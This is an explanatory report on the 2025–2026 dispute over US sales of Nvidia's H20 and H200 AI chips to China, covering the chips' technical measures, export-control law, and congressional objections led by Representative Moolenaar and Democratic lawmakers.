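# Congressional resistance to advanced AI chip sales to China in 2025

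## The chips, the licensing law and the decisions of 2025

The United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022 to slow China's progress in military and intelligence computing and keep an American lead in AI. In 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump stopped Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling China the H20, a chip with reduced performance. It then let those sales resume, and in December it approved sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. Members of Congress from both parties objected. They wrote letters, introduced bills and tried to add limits to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which passes every year and so lawmakers use it to pass unrelated measures. The argument continued through 2026.

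### What the chips do

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. GPUs perform a very large number of simple calculations at once. This suits AI because the central work of an AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers, a job that splits easily into parts (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

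The chips have two uses, training and inference. In training, a developer creates a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting it along the way. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, notes that both need heavy parallel processing. Training ties together a great many chips for a long time and is usually limited by how fast they calculate. In inference, the chip must keep fetching the model's stored numbers from memory and does comparatively little arithmetic with each, so the processor often waits for data. Inference is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Institute for Progress, a Washington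 think tank, makes the same distinction. Training also needs high memory bandwidth, however, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025).

The three Nvidia chips that matter most in the dispute are the H20 and H200, from the Hopper generation, and the B300, the flagship of the next generation, Blackwell. The table gives each chip's release year, memory bandwidth, and total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of computing speed.

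| Chip | Year | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2024 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 2024 | 15,840 | 4.8 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 2025 | about 56,000 to 60,000 | 8.0 |

The TPP figures for the two Hopper chips come from Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* (2025), and the memory figures match those in *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. For the B300, MUFG gives a TPP of 60,000, while Del Sozzo and colleagues put it at 23.6 times that of the H20, which is about 56,000.

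The table shows that the H200 has 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20 but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Nvidia made the H20 for China by sharply reducing its processing performance while keeping its memory fast. The chip is therefore weak for training, but Khan and colleagues call it highly competitive on price for some inference work. Claims that the H20 is obsolete or dangerous are usually based on only one of these measures.

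The H200 is a full-strength product that American companies buy for themselves. It has the same processor as the H100 of 2022, with more and faster memory. The more powerful B300, a Blackwell chip, combines two processor dies and eight stacks of memory in one package, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Nvidia also planned a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market, the B30A, with one die and four stacks. It reportedly offered half the B300's performance at about half the price. It would still have had nearly twice the TPP of the H200, though with somewhat less memory bandwidth.

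### How the rules measure a chip

Two of the numbers that decide a chip's legal status come from simple formulas. Del Sozzo and colleagues set out the first:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication followed by one addition, so the formula counts it as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to work with, and a chip may do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length evens this out. If a chip still scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The rules also exclude the speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, which manufacturers often include in their advertising.

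Khan and colleagues put the speed of a full Hopper chip, such as the H200, at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, which matches the figure in the table to within rounding.

The B300 is less straightforward because its TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips cannot do. According to Khan and colleagues, it performs three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8, so its 8-bit TPP is about two-thirds of the headline figure. That is roughly two and a half times the H200's TPP, compared with more than three and a half times in the table. They also found that most developers did not yet train models in 4-bit arithmetic. Buyers who link thousands of chips together care more about performance per dollar than performance per chip. Khan and colleagues estimated that, per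 dollar, the H200 delivered 70% of the B300's 8-bit processing and about the same memory bandwidth. TPP is a serviceable legal measure, but the ratio of two chips' TPPs can overstate how much they differ in use.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's die (its piece of silicon) in square millimeters. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules and decides license applications, restricted chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which had essentially the same processors as the banned chips but slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and added performance density, which it described as a way to preempt future workarounds. If the rules limited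 only TPP, a company could sell many small chips, each under the limit, for the buyer to wire together. Limiting performance density restricts those small chips too.

By 2025 the thresholds had two tiers. The upper tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

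Nvidia designed the H20 to fit within these limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, so only the test for chips above 1,600 could restrict it. The H20 passes that test if its density is below 3.2, which requires a die larger than 740 square millimeters. The Hopper die measures about 814 square millimeters, giving a density of 2.9. The H200's TPP is more than three times the upper-tier limit.

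Neither formula includes memory bandwidth, the H20's one real strength. Because the published thresholds did not capture that strength, the government had to restrict the chip by other means in April 2025.

### Who controls exports

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, but for decades Congress has delegated much of this power to the executive branch. As Khawam recounts, it has passed four comprehensive laws since 1949 on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The current law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), was enacted as part of a defense bill, the NDAA for fiscal year 2019.

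Under ECRA, the president must control exports of dual-use goods to protect national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the purpose as restricting exports that would add substantially to another country's military strength. The power extends to goods that a foreign buyer re-exports to a third country, and to foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content. It therefore covers Nvidia's chips even though TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them.

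BIS exercises this authority day to day. It keeps a list of controlled goods and decides, by type of good and destination, which sales need an export license, the government permission required to ship a controlled item abroad. For each kind of sale, it also sets a policy for judging applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS normally refuses. Under case-by-case review, it and other agencies weigh each application on its facts. Some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as effectively a ban, and companies seldom apply under one. When BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

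The executive can tighten or loosen controls by changing which chips need a license or how readily it grants one. ECRA does not specify any chip, TPP threshold or review policy; these are all in regulations that BIS can rewrite. ECRA also exempts BIS from publishing a proposal and taking public comments before it changes a rule, as most agencies do.

Congress can take back authority it has delegated. In the NDAA for fiscal year 1999, it reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved control over their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department because it was worried about technology reaching China. But BIS can change a chip's status in a day, while Congress must pass a bill through both chambers and then get either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The signature is hard to count on when the bill concerns the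 president's own policy.

### The committees

Such a bill normally has to get through a committee first. The chambers' rules assign export controls to the Committee on Foreign Affairs in the House and the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs in the Senate. Even the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, which would only require a report on how well the chip controls work, went to House Foreign Affairs. The same committee advanced a group of bipartisan export control bills in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to let Congress review chip exports, would give House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking advance notice of licenses.

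The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, or House China committee, was the committee that objected most visibly in 2025. The House created it in 2023 to investigate and recommend policy, but gave it no legislative jurisdiction. It can hold hearings, ask companies and officials for documents, and publish letters and reports. It cannot take up a bill, amend it and send it to the House floor. Its members can introduce bills like any other representative, but a bill on chip exports then goes to the Foreign Affairs Committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a vote.

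The Chip Security Act, aimed at smuggling, had Republican and Democratic sponsors in both chambers, but no committee had taken it up by August 2025. That month, Axios reported that John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House China committee, was questioning the administration's chip policy. His committee could only try to persuade the Commerce Department to refuse licenses, the committees with jurisdiction to act, or colleagues to put chip limits into the NDAA, which the armed services committees write.

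### The decisions, April 2025 to January 2026

The executive took each of the following steps without a vote in Congress.

- On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and on April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Both dates come from Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, and Fortune (2025) reported that the restriction also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.
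- In July 2025 the administration reversed itself and said that it would allow H20 sales. The MI308 was to return to the Chinese market as well.
- In August 2025 BIS approved sales of both chips on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records. The White House confirmed the 15% share that month, and critics at once disputed its legality.
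- In November 2025 the administration decided against exporting a version of Blackwell to China.
- On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25% of the sales going to the government. Blackwell chips stayed off limits, Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) reported.
- On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on chips of the H200's class, as the means of collecting that share. The next day BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing.

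The April decision was the costliest for Nvidia in the short run. The company first warned of charges of up to about $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and later reported a charge of $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). The decision was also the least public. BIS notified companies directly and did not amend its published thresholds, which the H20 still complied with. Accounts of the new limit differ. Nvidia's filing describes the requirement as covering the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the limit at 1.1 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about a quarter of what the H20 has. In both accounts, the government had begun to control memory bandwidth, which its published regulations still did not mention in December 2025.

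The president announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China before the regulations changed, and they carried a presumption of denial for the chip until January 15. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided that they were already on sale in the United States. The H200 is well below both limits, while the B300 exceeds them. The B30A would have met the bandwidth limit but exceeded the TPP limit, at about 30,000. Exporters still need a license for every H200 they send to China, and the bureau may refuse one.

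## The House China committee's case against the sales

John Moolenaar's committee could neither refuse a license nor send a bill to the House floor, so he wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who could act. He sent at least five letters between July 2025 and January 2026, and he alone signed them. He praised the president, included considerable technical detail and, in four of the five, asked for a briefing by a set date. In 2025 Moolenaar wanted American companies to keep selling AI chips to China, as long as the chips were only slightly better than China's own.

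### The DeepSeek report

Much of Moolenaar's evidence concerned DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 rivaled American systems at a fraction of their reported cost. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, so it needs a lot of computing power for inference, a task the H20 is well suited to.

On January 29, the House China committee's leaders, Moolenaar and senior Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, asked National Security Advisor Michael Waltz to consider export controls on the H20, but set no deadline (House Select Committee on China, 2025). Citing a researcher's blog, they wrote that DeepSeek had made "extensive use" of the chip. Some commentators had taken R1 as proof that export controls did not work. The two lawmakers replied that DeepSeek's own founder had called the embargo on high-end chips a major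 obstacle, and that the company had also relied on the H800, which Nvidia designed to fall outside the first controls. They concluded that the government should update its rules more often.

The House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on April 16, a week after the government told Nvidia it needed a license for the H20. Moolenaar's later letters rely on this report. The committee found that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China, that the model censored its answers as Chinese law requires, and that DeepSeek had very probably trained it on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. The last finding had the best support, including a written statement from OpenAI, although OpenAI competes with DeepSeek.

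The finding on chips was more tentative. The committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of restricted chips. It took its numbers from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which estimated that DeepSeek had access to 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. Two-thirds of these were H20s and H800s, which complied with the export rules at the time, so the estimate, if right, mostly shows how much computing power a Chinese company could buy within the rules.

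There was also separate evidence of smuggling. Singapore had charged three people in a case that press reports linked to Nvidia chips for DeepSeek. The committee also noted that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's sales in one quarter of 2024, while goods shipped there brought in less than 2% of revenue. It said only that the gap "raises questions", which is fair, since a company can have ordinary reasons to pay for goods in one country and receive them in another.

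The committee recommended controls on chips that perform well in inference, including the H20. It also recommended limiting remote access and requiring that some exported chips be able to verify their location. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also asked Nvidia for information on customers from 11 Asian countries.

### July 2025: what to compare the H20 with

In mid-July Nvidia announced that it would apply to sell the H20 in China again. Lutnick played down the decision by saying that Beijing was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, according to The Hill. In a July 18 letter to Lutnick, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) replied that the H20 should instead be compared with the chips a Chinese company could otherwise get in large quantities, because the controls exist to keep China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA),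 from developing advanced AI. The H20 could be better than any of those chips even if it is only Nvidia's fourth best.

Moolenaar argued that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could not supply the buyers who would be refused the H20. He was answering the objection that refusing these sales would send buyers to Huawei and help it grow. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, had told Congress that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. American companies expected to deploy more than 14 million. The 70-to-1 gap suggests that Huawei had little spare capacity, although the chips counted differ greatly in power and Kessler's number is an official estimate rather than an independent one.

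Moolenaar supported his argument with three technical claims, none of them as firm as he made it sound.

In July, Moolenaar wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could produce, particularly in memory. The H20 has fast memory but low processing performance. In a 2026 report on how China obtains AI technology, the House Select Committee on China described Huawei's Ascend 910C as generally comparable to Nvidia's H100, which is several times faster than the H20 at calculation. Moolenaar's claim can therefore be true if it is limited to memory, or if the 910C does not count as a Chinese product. He took up the second possibility in December.

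He also wrote that the April report had "detailed" how H20s directly enabled R1. The report contains no such finding. It estimates that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s, and one may reasonably guess that the company used them for a reasoning model.

Moolenaar's claim about Tencent, a Chinese internet company, rests on a series of deductions by the Institute for Progress. Tencent had reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. A model of that size would almost certainly need a cluster capable of more than 200 quadrillion calculations per second, or about 4,550 H20s. American rules define a cluster that powerful as a supercomputer and restrict the use of American chips in supercomputers in China, so Tencent's cluster would have broken the rules. Moolenaar called this "growing evidence" of violations, but he cited no direct count of the chips. His press release for the House Select Committee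 on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, referred only to "possible violations". If Tencent did train a large model on H20s, however, the chip's weakness in training offers less protection than its defenders suppose.

Moolenaar proposed that the Commerce Department tie its limits to "a slight technical improvement" over China's own chips. He asked Lutnick for a briefing by August 8 on how the department would judge the new applications, how many H20s it expected to go to China and who would receive them, what had changed since April, and how it would keep the chips from the PLA. He had supported the April ban but did not ask Lutnick to refuse the applications.

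Four days later he gave two speeches in Washington. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* reports that he agreed the sales would help make American technology the global standard and bring in money for the next generation of chips. He disagreed about how good the chips should be.

### August 2025: the rolling technical threshold

On August 25 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) turned the idea into a proposal with two limits, one on each chip and one on the total. The chip limit, which he called a rolling technical threshold, would let American companies sell China chips at most marginally better than the best that Chinese factories produced "at a commercially relevant scale". The intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year, and BIS would adjust the threshold accordingly.

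Under Moolenaar's proposal, BIS would define the threshold by total processing performance, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth. He wrote that BIS already used all four. This was only loosely true, because connection speed and memory bandwidth appeared in the April notice to Nvidia but not in the published thresholds. His proposal would have added these two measures, on which the H20 was strong, to the regular rules.

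The limit on the total would hold China's computing power for AI to 10% of America's. It would count both the chips that China made and the chips it bought, so the room for imports would be:

permitted imports = 10% of the US total − China's own production

Moolenaar's figures give a rough idea of how many chips China could have imported under the August plan. If all chips were equal and only those of 2025 counted, ten percent of America's 14 million would be 1.4 million, and subtracting Huawei's 200,000 would leave 1.2 million. A real calculation would weight each chip by its speed and include chips from earlier years. For comparison, the April report cited an estimate that Nvidia had made just over a million chips for the Chinese market since March 2024. The August plan would still have allowed large sales to China, though of weaker chips.

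Each limit covers a gap in the other. With a threshold alone, China could buy modest chips in enormous numbers and link them together, which Moolenaar called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips." With a cap on the total alone, it could use its whole allowance on the world's best chips. When Chinese factories make a better chip, the threshold rises and Nvidia is allowed to sell a better one too, but when they make more chips, the room for imports shrinks.

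One weakness of the plan is that BIS can block China's chip imports but not its domestic production. If that production passed 10% of the American total, the cap would rule out all sales and China would still exceed it. China would also no longer depend on American chips.

Moolenaar wanted China to remain dependent on American chips. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips slightly better than Huawei's, they have a reason to keep buying from Nvidia instead of Huawei. Because the margin is small, the sales give the PLA little that it could not have had anyway. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, puts dependence ahead of limits on China's capabilities. Moolenaar also wanted American cloud companies to rent chips to Chinese customers up to the same threshold, provided that they checked who the customers were,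 logged their work, and turned away the military and anyone training a frontier model. He supported chip sales to China, but on terms that would have excluded the H20 as he described it.

Moolenaar also gave a commercial reason for the limits. He argued that chips even moderately better than China's own would help Chinese AI companies compete with American developers such as OpenAI and Google, and with American companies that rent out computing power. Nvidia's sales to China could therefore hurt its American customers, and he asked that American buyers have priority.

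The plan assumes that China will keep buying. Moolenaar cited a *Financial Times* report that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei chips, and concluded that Chinese developers would have no viable alternative "for the foreseeable future." He mentioned Beijing's stated security concerns about Nvidia's chips but dismissed them. But a government determined to end its dependence on a supplier can tell its companies to use worse chips. His warning that China might sell Iran drone swarms running DeepSeek's software was hypothetical and not based on an actual case.

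The letter contained no deadline and did not request a briefing. Moolenaar offered to help BIS work out the definitions.

### December 2025: who made Huawei's chip

Four days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Lutnick again. Bloomberg had reported that the decision was influenced by White House officials' belief that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. The officials also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910C chips in 2026. If they were right on both points, the H200 would give China little beyond what it would soon have anyway.

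Moolenaar accepted that one Huawei CloudMatrix outperforms one NVL72, but the CloudMatrix uses 384 chips and the NVL72 uses 72. China has enough electricity to run inefficient systems, but it is short of chips. Moolenaar therefore argued that a country's total computing power matters more than the performance of any one system. By that measure he put the United States far ahead, with roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power, a figure drawn from the research group Epoch AI's data on clusters of AI chips. On that figure, his 10% cap would leave China with 7.5% of the world total.

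Moolenaar then questioned whether the 910C was Chinese at all. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to analyze them, had found that TSMC in Taiwan made some of its critical components and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea made others. TSMC had produced nearly three million chips for a shell company that passed them to Huawei. With that supply cut off, Huawei would have to make the 910C in China, and Moolenaar thought it "far from clear" that the company could do so at scale, or at all.

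Under a rolling threshold, what Nvidia may sell depends on where the 910C was made. If China can mass-produce a chip comparable to the H100, Nvidia may sell one slightly better than the H100. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so it might fail that test only on memory bandwidth. If the 910C came from Taiwan and cannot be made in quantity in China, the threshold drops to some weaker chip and the H200 is far above it. Moolenaar's framework therefore did not rule out the H200 by itself, and his case also depended on his account of Huawei being correct.

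Moolenaar's evidence varied in quality. The TechInsights finding, which he knew through Bloomberg, came from physical examination. It shows where Huawei got its existing chips but does not directly show what Chinese factories can do next. On that question, Moolenaar cited Huawei's planned 910D, which he called a step backward in capability and a "tacit admission" that China could not reproduce the 910C. His source for the 910D was an article on AInvest, an investment website, and the admission was his own interpretation. His statement that DeepSeek now depended on smuggled Nvidia chips came from Bloomberg's summary of a report in *The Information*.

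Moolenaar avoided attacking the president. He credited Trump with the controls that had secured the American lead, although the restrictions on AI chips date from October 2022, under Joe Biden. The first Trump administration did get the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Moolenaar expressed "serious concerns" about giving China potentially millions of chips that were generations ahead of its own, and asked for a briefing by January 15, 2026, on the evidence behind the decision. BIS opened case-by-case review for the H200 on January 15.

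### January 2026: memory and military use

On January 14, Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), praised the new rule's requirement that exporters certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. But he said they might be unable to certify this because the H200 uses the same scarce type of memory as some Blackwell chips. According to press reports, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s and Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, so Nvidia would have to build the other 1.3 million or more with memory that American customers also wanted. Moolenaar asked for a briefing by January 25 on how much of this memory was available and how the shortage would affect licenses.

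Two weeks later, in his letter of January 28, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) did the same with the condition on military use, this time drawing on records that Nvidia had given the committee about its work with DeepSeek. The records showed that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train its V3 model more efficiently on H800s, through what Nvidia called "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for its own business customers.

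Moolenaar quoted Nvidia's internal reporting that V3 needed only 2.788 million hours of H800 time. DeepSeek had already published that number, and Allen, an analyst who discussed it in testimony to Congress, pointed out that it covers only the final training run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments before it. Nvidia's part in the work was new information. The records provide little support for the earlier claim that the H20 made R1 possible, since they concern a different model and a different chip. They are more relevant to the H200, which has essentially the same processor as the H800, the weaker chip that DeepSeek used to get near-frontier results with Nvidia's help.

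The evidence that the PLA used DeepSeek came from two Washington think tanks. In March 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies reported that military hospitals and mobilization offices were using DeepSeek's models for what it described as non-combat duties. In October, the Jamestown Foundation cited procurement records and state media to show that the PLA was adopting and testing DeepSeek tools for command and intelligence work. DeepSeek gives its models away, so the PLA could have used them without buying anything from Nvidia. The House Select Committee on China nonetheless headlined its press release "Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army" and wrote in it that the PLA had "procured" Nvidia's products. But in the letter, Moolenaar showed the PLA using DeepSeek's models, not Nvidia's chips.

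DeepSeek looked like a civilian laboratory when Nvidia helped it. It was on no American blacklist, and nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor. The PLA later began using DeepSeek's models. The H200 rule requires exporters to certify that their chips will not serve military users, and Nvidia could not have judged that correctly about DeepSeek. Moolenaar doubted that anyone could judge it about any Chinese buyer, because Chinese policy deliberately joins civilian and military research and Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services. He wanted the condition enforced rigorously "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether."

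This differs greatly from the position Moolenaar took in August. If no Chinese company is reliably civilian, it is unclear why the United States should sell chips to any of them, whatever the performance threshold. The two positions are compatible if a mistake about the buyer matters more when the chip is more powerful. The PLA gains little from a chip barely better than Huawei's, but a good deal from an H200. Moolenaar did not make this distinction explicit, however, and his argument about certification sets no limit on which chips it would rule out.

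He asked the Commerce Department for guidance on keeping military users from getting the kind of access the PLA had gained through DeepSeek. He also wanted rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States, because the security company CrowdStrike had found that R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt involved topics sensitive in China, though it could not determine why. He requested a briefing on all this by February 13.

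### From a proposal to a bill

In April 2026 Moolenaar introduced the threshold in the House as the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act*, or SCALE Act. The bill specifies what he had left vague in August and is stricter on nearly every point.

| | August 2025 proposal | SCALE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Best chip allowed | Marginally better than China's best chip made at scale | Up to 110% of that chip's performance |
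| Meaning of "at scale" | A "commercially relevant" volume | Enough to meet 25% of a year's demand |
| Limit on the total | 10% of US computing power | Presumption of denial above 5% |
| What the total includes | Chips made in China or sold to China | Also chips abroad that Chinese companies own or use remotely |

The bill counts a chip as Chinese only if a factory in China made it, which adopts Moolenaar's position in the dispute over the 910C. The performance limit could not fall from one year to the next unless the commerce secretary gave Congress a written national security reason. The bill does not require the secretary to approve sales of chips below the limit.

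The test of scale matters most. If no Chinese chip meets a quarter of demand, the bill requires BIS to deny every application for the chips it covers. Huawei's 200,000 chips would pass the test only if total demand were 800,000 or less, and Moolenaar's January letter put Chinese orders for the H200 alone at more than two million. These figures come from different years and exclude demand from the bill's other countries of concern, which would raise the total. Even so, on the committee's own numbers, the SCALE Act would begin as a ban and loosen only as Chinese factories caught up. The committee seems to have intended this, since its 2026 report recommended the bill as a way to keep Beijing from importing advanced chips "when it has no at-scale indigenous alternative."

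The bill appears not to cover the H20, the chip that started the dispute, unless the secretary adds it by regulation. The bill defines AI hardware by the existing control categories, and the H20 falls below their thresholds.

The committee's view of cloud services hardened as well. In August 2025 Moolenaar had presented rented chips as another way to keep Chinese customers dependent, but the 2026 report describes them as a loophole. It cites reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Its recommendation is headed "Prohibit Chinese entities from having cloud access." The committee also noted reports that Beijing had approved purchases that could bring more than 400,000 H200s to leading Chinese companies. It argued that each chip would ease China's shortage while using up memory and factory capacity that American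 companies needed.

AIP's bill tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), lists no cosponsors for the bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, lists three chip bills that senators planned to put into the defense bill that July, and the SCALE Act is not among them.

By the autumn Moolenaar had more powerful allies and had turned his attention to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On November 5 he and the Republican chairmen of the Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, asked Huang for a closed-door briefing on his contacts with an executive of a company called Megaspeed, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). Press reports had described the executive as a Chinese intelligence asset, a description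 Huang disputes. A week later the chairmen repeated the request and extended it to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to Kessler, according to the committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026).

Huang had by then resigned, though Nvidia soon reinstated him. Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called on Congress to put export controls into the year-end defense bill in the committee's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026). Huang testified on December 1 and Teter on December 2. In a committee statement, Moolenaar complained that Teter could not give "straight answers" about Nvidia's compliance with export controls.

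## The objection to bargaining with security controls

Moolenaar objected mostly to how powerful the chips were. Democrats led a different objection, that the government should lift a security control only for security reasons, never in return for money or a trade deal. One can hold this view without deciding how dangerous the H20 is. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, declined to judge the technical questions and wrote only that officials should base the decision on impartial analysis and objective security criteria.

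### Chips for magnets

In July 2025 two cabinet members publicly linked the H20 to the trade talks with China. Lutnick told a reporter that the administration had put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets", referring to China's limits on rare earth exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" that American officials had used at talks in Geneva and London. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, quoted both men in a July 27 letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

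Krishnamoorthi and Meeks objected that the administration was either letting China have a chip that threatened national security, as it had said of the H20 in April, or had blocked a major American company's sales of a harmless chip to gain leverage in tariff talks. Officials could also have changed their minds about the H20 after April, and Bessent did claim that Huawei already had an equivalent chip. But he and Lutnick had both described the decision as part of an exchange.

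The letter also accused the administration of contradicting sworn testimony. At a hearing on June 12, Meeks had asked Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he had approved any controls to strengthen the American position in trade talks. Kessler said he had not, and that BIS imposed controls for security and foreign policy reasons. The contradiction is weaker than the two Democrats suggested. Kessler was explaining why BIS imposes controls, while the cabinet members were describing how the administration later used one. The administration could have restricted the chip for good security reasons and still traded the restriction away three months later.

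In their most serious charge, they wrote that they "no longer have confidence" that the administration was following the evidence-based review by several departments that ECRA requires. They relied on a single *New York Times* report that Trump had decided to lift the H20 restrictions by the end of an hour-long meeting with Jensen Huang. They inferred that, if the report was right, he had not first consulted the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, but the departments could have given their advice before the meeting.

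The letter also gave the administration grounds for a reply. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks quoted ECRA's stated purposes, which include advancing foreign policy as well as protecting security, and they called American dependence on Chinese minerals a known weakness of the defense industry. If selling the chips secured access to magnets that weapons makers need, the administration could defend the exchange as a gain for security. The dispute would then be about whether that access was worth the chip sales.

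In a letter of July 29, Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complained that the administration had eased the controls "seemingly without securing anything in return", whether on minerals, unfair trade practices, fentanyl or Russia's war in Ukraine (Shaheen, 2025). She asked Lutnick what he had sought from Beijing and what he had obtained. Her complaint implies that a better bargain might have been acceptable.

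Five other Democratic senators, including minority leader Chuck Schumer, rejected the bargaining itself. They told Lutnick that the country should not trade away technological advantages as concessions in a negotiation, and objected that nobody had consulted Congress, according to *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2025).

The view also had support outside the Democratic Party. On July 28 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) released a letter to Lutnick from 20 former officials and policy experts. The signers included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass. "This is not a question of trade," they wrote. They warned that the reversal might encourage China to ask for more, and that any of the 24 other countries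 whose buyers needed licenses for such chips might do the same.

### The 15% payment

On August 11 Trump confirmed that he had negotiated what he called "a little deal" with Nvidia and AMD. In exchange for licenses to sell the H20 and MI308 chips in China, the companies would pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Trump had first asked Nvidia for 20%, according to Fortune (2025). He defended the sale by calling the H20 "obsolete". The Commerce Department was still working out the legal details.

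Nvidia had expected to sell about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that, at 15%, the company would have owed the government about $1.1 billion on those sales. An Nvidia spokesperson said only that the company follows the rules the government sets.

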